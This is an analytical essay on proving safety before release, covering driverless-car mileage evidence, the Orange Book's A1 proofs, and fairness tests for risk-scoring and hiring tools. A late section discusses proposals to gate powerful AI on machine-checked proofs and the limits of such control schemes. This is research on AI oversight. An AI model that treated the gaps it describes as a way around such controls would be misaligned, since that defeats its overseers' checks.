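Test driving alone cannot verify, before release, that driverless cars meet the standard of "safer than a human driver" for deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025), a contributor to an engineers' mailing list accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, but a company with that many cars on the road has already released its product. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators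 revise as evidence comes in, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

### The cost of waiting for near-perfection

RAND had already argued, in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), that waiting for perfect cars would leave the driving to people, who are far from perfect. Kalra and her colleague David Groves quantified this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

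RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. These cars account for 80 percent of driving after only 30 years, but save just 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

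Few of the lives that early release would save come from the first cars being slightly safer. If 1 percent of American driving switched to cars that were 10 percent safer, the switch would prevent about 40 of roughly 40,000 deaths a year. Nearly all the benefit depends on assuming that early release makes the cars improve sooner and gets more people using them sooner. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model predicts neither improvement nor adoption. Users enter their own guesses about both, and the model calculates the deaths.

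The assumption that driverless cars need widespread deployment to improve quickly looks weaker now than it did in 2017. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting might do no harm if cars could improve quickly without it, but called this implausible. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, has since reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its cars had by then driven 271 million driverless miles, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. That suggests a company can get most of the way to near-perfection with a small fleet, at least on the city streets it has chosen. But Waymo needed some public driving to get there, and a gate that required near-perfection before the first driverless trip would have prevented much of it.

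The model does not include public reaction as an input. Groves told Transport Topics (*Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*) that if early deaths shocked an unprepared public, the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". That is as long as the delay in the near-perfect scenario, so such a backlash could cancel the benefit of early release. Partly for this reason, the report ended by suggesting that "a middle ground" might save the most lives, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

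Kalra's two studies also conflict. By the formula above, a car that was 10 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles before anyone could prove from deaths that it was safer at all, so a regulator who wanted to follow the early-release policy could not tell whether a car qualified. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

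### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, which few of its competitors do. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less common, with roughly 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 percent less common, and those with cyclists 86 percent less common.

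Waymo calculates the human figure from police records in the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury rate, because drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the reports that driverless car companies had sent to federal regulators between 2021 and 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that might qualify in about 50 million miles. This was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, with a 95 percent confidence interval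 of 60 to 75 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

The two studies agree on the reduction but not on how often human drivers crash. The human injury rate is 3.77 per million miles in Waymo's study and 1.49 in the IIHS study. The periods and areas differ somewhat, and the IIHS researchers did not adjust for unreported crashes or for busier neighbourhoods. Waymo's injury rate is still 55 percent lower in the comparison least favourable to it, which sets Waymo's own count of its crashes against the lower human rate. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore solid, though the exact size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

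Some details are less reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco and none in Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistent police reporting. Almost half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of how well the software drives. The analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

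It remains uncertain whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a newer US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance that must be driven without a death to show an improvement to 250 million miles. Waymo has driven further than that, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death, whoever was to blame, raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. The national rate also covers motorways and country roads, so it is a poor match for Waymo's driving. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths.

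Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

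### Cruise: one crash and an incomplete account

General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had meant to play all of it, that a bad internet connection had probably prevented this, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.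 Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators, and a month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

Earlier in 2023, researchers working with Cruise had reported that its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers. One more crash would hardly have changed that average, so a standard based strictly on comparison with human drivers would have let Cruise keep operating. The DMV still had two good reasons to act. First, the car had misjudged what kind of collision it was in, and every other Cruise car ran the same software, so the company had to recall all 950. Second, California's gate relied on companies' own reports, so a company that left out the worst part of a crash gave officials reason to doubt its other figures too.

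The DMV cited both the crash and disclosure, but the three-week gap before the suspension suggests that disclosure mattered at least as much. Waymo kept operating after one of its cars struck a 9-year-old in a school zone, though federal investigators opened an inquiry. The child's injuries were minor, so the cases are not equivalent.

### Asking more of a machine than of a person

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This double standard is hard to defend if the only aim is to save as many lives as possible.

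There are good reasons to require driverless cars to be safer than the average human driver. The average includes drunk drivers, whom the law tries to keep off the road, so a sober, careful person who switched to a car of average safety would be in more danger than before. Alcohol, distraction and tiredness figured in up to about half of fatal crashes in the statistics that Kalra and Paddock cite. A careful driver's death rate might therefore be around half the average, which would roughly double the miles needed to show that a driverless car matches it. A software fault can also affect thousands of cars at once, unlike one person's bad habits. Even if driverless cars lowered the average risk, they could increase the danger to cyclists or pedestrians, who did not choose to share the road with them. The British draft has a principle against that.

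Britain's choice of a careful driver answers the first of these objections, but a careful driver's crash rate is hard to measure. Police record crashes by drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate that rate directly. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all drivers.

A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a fixed improvement on the average, such as half the injury crashes. Many who answered the British government's earlier call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard, and research the government cites found that a higher one could significantly increase public support. Industry replied that nobody could measure anything higher, but that is no longer true for injuries. A fleet with the injury rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, 0.28 per million miles, would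 need to drive about 16 million miles to show that its rate was less than half the human rate they found. British trials are too small to cover that distance, but Waymo drove nearly as far in San Francisco alone in 2024.

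## Secure computer systems: the rating that required mathematical proof

Mileage is useful evidence about a driverless car because other road users rarely try to make it crash, but spies try to defeat a computer that holds military secrets, and they need only one mistake that its testers missed. In the early 1980s, the US Defense Department therefore began to ask for mathematical proof as well as tests. It published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, in August 1983 and reissued it as an official standard two years later (Department of Defense, 1985).

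The problem dated from the 1960s, when computers began to serve many users at once. The Air Force's transport command wanted people without security clearances to share a machine that sometimes held details of classified missions. In 1970 an expert panel reported that no existing technology could do this safely. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a second panel's report, which said that friendly attackers known as tiger teams had beaten the security controls of every system they tried.

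The Orange Book sorted commercial systems into seven classes, from lowest to highest D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. D was for systems that failed to qualify for any other class. The C classes required ordinary controls such as logins and, at C2, audit records. The B classes added secrecy labels that users could not override, and A1 added mathematical proof. A centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products free of charge. Companies could sell unrated computers, so the rating was a gate only when a government buyer required it.

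### What A1 developers had to prove

An A1 developer began with a formal model, which is a mathematical statement of what "secure" means. The usual choice was the Bell–LaPadula model, which gives every program and file a level, such as secret or top secret. If L(p) is the level of a program and L(f) the level of a file, the model has two main rules:

p may read f only if L(p) ≥ L(f)

p may write to f only if L(p) ≤ L(f)

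The first rule stops someone with a secret clearance from opening a top-secret file. The second stops a program that has read top-secret data from copying it into a file that less trusted people can open, even if the program contains hidden malicious code. The developer then wrote a formal specification that described in logic what each operation did. The proof showed that if the system started in a state that obeyed the rules, no specified operation could lead to a state that broke them.

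Developers argued informally that the program matched its specification and tested it, but they did not have to prove it. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a class above A1, called A2, that required proof down to the code. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the first draft called A2 "well beyond the state-of-the-art". He and his colleagues dropped the class before publication. In one early project, trained specialists had verified between two and six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. The core of the first system to reach A1 had about 10,000 lines, and at that pace one specialist would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify it.

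Two experts in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Moore, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", because verifying a design proves little about a program that may not follow it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it. He said that a system's maker would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved the whole system, and that the quickest benefit came from showing that a design was wrong. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, reports that this happened with LOCK, another system aimed at A1, where the developers' consistency checks often exposed flaws in specifications, designs and running software. Design proofs were therefore useful mainly for finding mistakes.

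The two rules also missed some leaks, known as "covert channels". A program with access to secrets can signal to another program, one binary digit at a time, by keeping the processor busy or leaving it idle. Closing all these channels in a real machine slowed it down too much, so developers of one influential system settled for reducing the leaks to "acceptable bandwidths". A 1976 analysis also showed that no general procedure could certify every possible system as secure. The Orange Book did not require zero leakage, which would have been impossible.

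An insecure system could also be proved secure if the proof started from a flawed definition of security. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer, System Z, that answered any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest secrecy level. Anyone could then read anything, yet the model's two rules still held and its central theorem still applied. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model.

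### Four evaluations at the top

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, four of them at A1. Some products were evaluated more than once, so the list may include fewer than four A1 systems. The first system to reach A1 was Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor, in 1985. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Its developers considered a proof of its communications security functions beyond the state of the art and did not attempt one.

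Companies could meet the A1 standard but could rarely profit from it. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, and the company gave up the formal work. The LOCK team finished its proofs and shipped a product but never completed the evaluation. According to Smith, the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to start again.

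The evaluators made matters worse. Much of the Orange Book's wording was vague, and settling what a phrase meant could take from weeks to years. Schaefer says these interpretations always seemed to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". As with food additives, the standard became stricter while its wording stayed the same. A draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a model for class C2, but RACF received the lower C1 rating when it was evaluated. Some companies cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete while the evaluators deliberated.

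Many contracts demanded A1 for computers whose users all had clearance for nearly everything on the machine, where B1 would have been enough. At least one demanded A2 so that the system would not become obsolete. But when the Air Force tried to require B2 at a time when only one product had that rating, a procurement officer blocked the requirement as anticompetitive. Buyers could hardly require a high rating until several companies had earned it, so companies had little reason to earn one.

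### Digital Equipment's abandoned kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, came close to an A1 rating. In 1981 it conceived a security kernel, a small core program that controls all access to data, for its VAX computers. The kernel divided one VAX into several virtual machines, each running a standard operating system, so customers could keep their existing software. A prototype was running by 1984, but full field tests with outside users did not begin until late 1989. The company cancelled the product in 1990.

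The proof seems to have been a bigger obstacle than speed. Karger, Zurko and colleagues report in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the kernel ran well enough for its developers to do their own work on it. But it had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and the team never finished the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. The team was still confident that the kernel would receive an A1 rating.

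Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the kernel because he saw too few customers. The hardware it ran on was near the end of its life, and the team had saved time by leaving out Ethernet support, which potential buyers wanted. Export controls would have hampered sales even to close allies. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

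The product spent nine years in development and never protected anyone's data. The proof was only one cause of the delay, and any product that took that long would have met a changed market. But the A1 requirements did add work that few customers would pay for when they could buy cheaper, newer systems without it.

### C2 by '92

By the late 1980s the NSA's centre had shifted its attention to a much lower class, C2. A 1987 policy required government agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted the requirement with the slogan "C2 by '92".

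Accounts differ on how well agencies complied. Lipner thinks the policy worked by default, because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated and it became hard to buy one without a rating. But the vendors were late. In his list, only 30 of the 76 evaluations were complete by the end of 1992, and the busiest year was 1994. Aldrich (1996), writing on a mailing list, complained that the Defense Department had ignored its own policy and bought MS-DOS, which had no user accounts. That is one person's opinion, but Schaefer recalls that even the centre's director and most of its office chiefs could not be persuaded to use the products it had rated. A person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for bids would imply strong security and the requirements would then be "waived, watered down". Agencies seem to have dropped the standard one purchase at a time, without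 any public decision to change it.

Vendors could also game the rating by narrowing what it covered. As of summer 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT held only for a stand-alone machine with its floppy disk drive disabled, though these conditions were no secret. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported advice that administrators restrict access to the power switch, the floppy drive and the case, and quoted experts who said that real offices rarely followed such guidelines. An agency that connected NT to a network was using a rated product in an unrated configuration.

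### The Common Criteria

By the 1990s European governments had their own schemes, and vendors were paying for two evaluations. At the end of the decade an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and the European schemes. The Orange Book had tied security features to assurance, so a system with stronger proof also had to have more features. The Common Criteria separated the two, and a vendor could propose which features and which parts of a product a laboratory would examine.

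There was a good reason for this, since a simple device with few functions is the easiest kind to verify and the Orange Book had no class for it. But Schaefer thought it harmful to let people "roll your own", because even sophisticated buyers would struggle to compare a huge number of slightly different certificates. One of the people behind the Orange Book told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers would pick and choose and "get hurt real bad".

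The certificates did not make much difference to attackers. From the late 1990s, independent researchers kept finding holes in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. It now specifies particular features and the tests for them, which leaves vendors less room to choose. The scheme made this change openly, and the gate still exists. Agencies must choose commercial products for national security systems from a certified list (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025).

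Lipner concludes that the Orange Book appears to have done more harm than good. He writes from a vendor's perspective, having cancelled the VAX kernel himself and later run Microsoft's secure development programme. Schaefer, who helped write the book, defends its seven fixed classes but agrees that slow evaluation drove companies away. Lipner credits the book with making vendors more aware of security, and the controls that class C2 required are now common. He leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

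### Proofs that reach the code

The drafters were right in 1982 that proving a whole kernel's code was out of reach. A group in Australia completed such a proof in 2009. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools. The team therefore verified fewer than two lines per working day, no faster than specialists did in the early 1980s, although it proved much more about each line.

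The Orange Book did little to bring that date forward, and may have delayed it. Developers seeking A1 had to use proof tools that the NSA's centre had endorsed. The centre required the tools' makers to convert them to Multics, an ageing shared system, and endorsed tools then fell under export controls. Stephen Walker, who had led the Defense Department's computer security programme, complained that this used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology.

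AI has since made such work much cheaper. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs. A small checking program can confirm each step of a proof, so users do not have to trust the model that wrote it.

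They do have to read what the proof covers. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is far stronger than running a million tests, but it does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. A program without memory errors can also still send a file to the wrong person. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and some 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Proofs that seL4 keeps information separate still do not cover leaks through timing, a kind of covert channel that also troubled the A1 developers. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets through timing effects in the processor.

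### Proof as a condition for running AI

Some researchers want to make proof a condition for running powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call it the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They propose that AI tools extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets requirements set by people. Special hardware would act as the gate, checking each proof and running only code that has a valid one. People could then use code from an AI they did not trust, because checking a proof does not take superhuman ability, even if finding one does.

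*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. The first two parts serve the same purpose as the formal model in A1, but they have to describe events outside the computer.

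*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, while the most worrying threats from AI involve physical and social systems too complex to model accurately. Suppose a law required proof that a DNA synthesis machine could never make anything harmful. An engineer could prove that its software rejects every sequence on a list. But proving that all other sequences are harmless would require a reliable mathematical model of what any piece of DNA might do in a human body, and nobody has one. Harm is even harder to define for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

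Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their guarantees hold only relative to the world model, and can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. A specification also does not have to capture everything people value, and can start with particular dangers in a limited setting. Nora Ammann, a co-author, similarly argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach does not depend on perfect models or absolute guarantees.

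These replies work well for an AI that controls a power grid, where engineers already have good models and can state which voltages are dangerous. They are less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. The A1 developers had a much easier task, because the military already had decades-old written rules about secrecy, and they still produced a definition that System Z satisfied. The meaning of "secure" also depended on the customer. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about preventing disclosure.

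Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal verification in time to help. The 123 libraries suggest that this was too pessimistic for ordinary software. But even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to define harm. If a law required proof of safety before a general-purpose model's release but let the company write the specification, the company could choose one that was easy to prove, much as Windows NT earned its C2 rating without a network.

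A narrower rule could be feasible. AI companies often run their models inside conventional programs that control which files and networks the models can use. A regulator could write the specification for such a program and require a proof that the code meets it. The proof would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice, and it would still rest on assumptions about the hardware, but an independent laboratory could check it.

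## Hiring and scoring systems: the demand for no bias

Courts use programs that score defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime, and employers use programs that score job applicants. A regulator who asks for proof that such a program is unbiased has to define bias, just as the A1 developers had to define security. If "no bias" means treating groups equally by every common definition, the requirements contradict each other in nearly all real cases. New York City and Colorado have both asked for less than that, but have achieved little so far.

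### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Among those who reoffended, black people were about half as likely as white people to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

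Northpointe looked instead at the defendants whom COMPAS had rated high risk. Roughly the same share of black and white defendants in this group reoffended, so a judge could read a high rating the same way for both. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found both patterns in the records of 6,150 defendants. It also proved that a program that was fair in Northpointe's sense could not also have equal error rates, because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

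### Why the definitions conflict

The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Each term is measured separately for each group of defendants. The base rate, p, is the share who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, the same measure as sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. Northpointe defended the program on the grounds that PPV was equal across groups, while ProPublica objected that FPR and TPR were not.

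If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ too. Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, and that PPV and TPR are 0.8 in both. The table shows the results for 1,000 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
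| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The equation gives the same rates, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B.

Closing that gap makes the program worse by another measure. The program could flag another 120 people in group B who would not reoffend, which would raise the false positive rate there to 20 percent. But then only half of the people flagged in group B would reoffend, compared with 80 percent in group A. Alternatively, it could cut the false positive rate in group A to 5 percent and keep PPV at 0.8. It could then flag only 125 people in group A, and would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders there instead of 100.

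Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. Their first condition is calibration: of the people who get a score of 30 percent, 30 percent should reoffend, in each group separately. The other two are that reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders should too. Call those averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

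p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

Once x and y are fixed, only one value of p fits, so the two groups must have the same base rate. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, when any value of p fits and the program predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

The conflict therefore disappears only when the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. With equal base rates, a program can meet all three conditions but won't necessarily do so. The simplest way is to give everyone the same score, which is useless to a judge. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a program can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a human judge who estimates risks faces the same limit.

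### What the theorems do not show

Some bias is avoidable despite the theorems, because a program can fail all the definitions at once or have a wider gap in error rates than it needs to. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, with equal PPV, the equation implies that the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica found that the actual rate was nearly twice as high, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders.

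The base rates may also be wrong. Courts usually know about arrests, not crimes, and Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, the records will exaggerate its base rate, and a program can be perfectly calibrated to those records while overstating the danger the group poses. The EU has tried to address flawed records with a rule on training data.

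The theorems also don't establish which definition to use. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice depends largely on what happens to the people a program flags. Suppose a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence. With the false positive rates in the table, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve 3.6 months longer on average than their counterparts in group B. If the label brings extra support instead, the same gap benefits group A.

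### The four-fifths rule

A regulator can avoid the contradiction by choosing one definition and allowing some tolerance, as US employment regulators did for hiring. Their four-fifths rule compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. If a group's rate is less than 80 percent of the highest rate, regulators generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8, so the tool just passes. The four-fifths threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of it does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

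Employers can meet this standard and check that they have, because they only have to count applicants. They do not need to know who would have done the job well, which is also the rule's main weakness as a measure of fairness.

A minimum impact ratio of 0.8 is also easy to game. A tool that passes 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.84, although it rejects four times as many women as men. An employer could set a generous cutoff for the tool and do the real selecting at a later stage. Many employers also use several tools in a row. If each of three tools has an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, all three meet the standard, but a woman is only 51 percent as likely as a man to get through them all. An auditor who can choose among data sets or versions of a model can report the one with the best ratio, a practice that researchers call "discrimination-hacking".

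### New York City: who decides that the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very low impact ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Yet early news reports, Gerchick and colleagues note, described the law as making companies prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias.

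Employers have a reason not to publish their ratios. One continuing violation can cost them at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices to applicants, spending up to half an hour on each site. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

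Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the missing audits do not prove that employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies using identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

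Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law or is not covered by it. This also means nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. An employer is gaming the law if it claims not to be covered but still lets the software decide in practice. To know whether this is happening, an outsider would need to see how managers use the scores.

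The published audits probably make hiring tools look less biased than they are. Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Yet auditors told a related research team that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the search for audits began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

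Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, since one audit contains many ratios. The finding also shows that some employers publish unfavourable figures, but the audits had other flaws that could hide bias.

About 16 percent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this when there are too few records. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results were no evidence about the tool. The law also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same software, so an employer can publish a ratio that mostly or entirely reflects how other companies hire.

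Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem, affecting 83 percent of the audits. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the impact ratio would be 0.53, not 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation wherever an audit gave the number of applicants with missing information, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

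The law's measure can also miss bias. For tools that give applicants a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that the measure could underestimate bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the most frequent auditors under the law.

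City officials did little to correct any of this. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement up to June of that year "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection agency waited for complaints, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

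The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. Better enforcement could correct faulty audits and catch clearly covered employers that don't comply. It would not change the definition that lets employers argue that the law doesn't cover them, or add a pass mark to the law.

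### Colorado: a duty repealed before it began

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) took a different approach in its AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205. Companies that developed or used AI for important decisions such as hiring would have had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024), the Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Companies that used such systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects.

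The Act required companies to take reasonable care, not to eliminate bias. As with the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the test was whether a company had made enough effort. A developer that met the Act's specific requirements could claim a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the state could try to rebut. The fairness theorems therefore did not make the duty impossible to meet. But the definition of discrimination set no numerical threshold like the one in the four-fifths rule, so a company could not be sure in advance how large a gap between groups would be unlawful.

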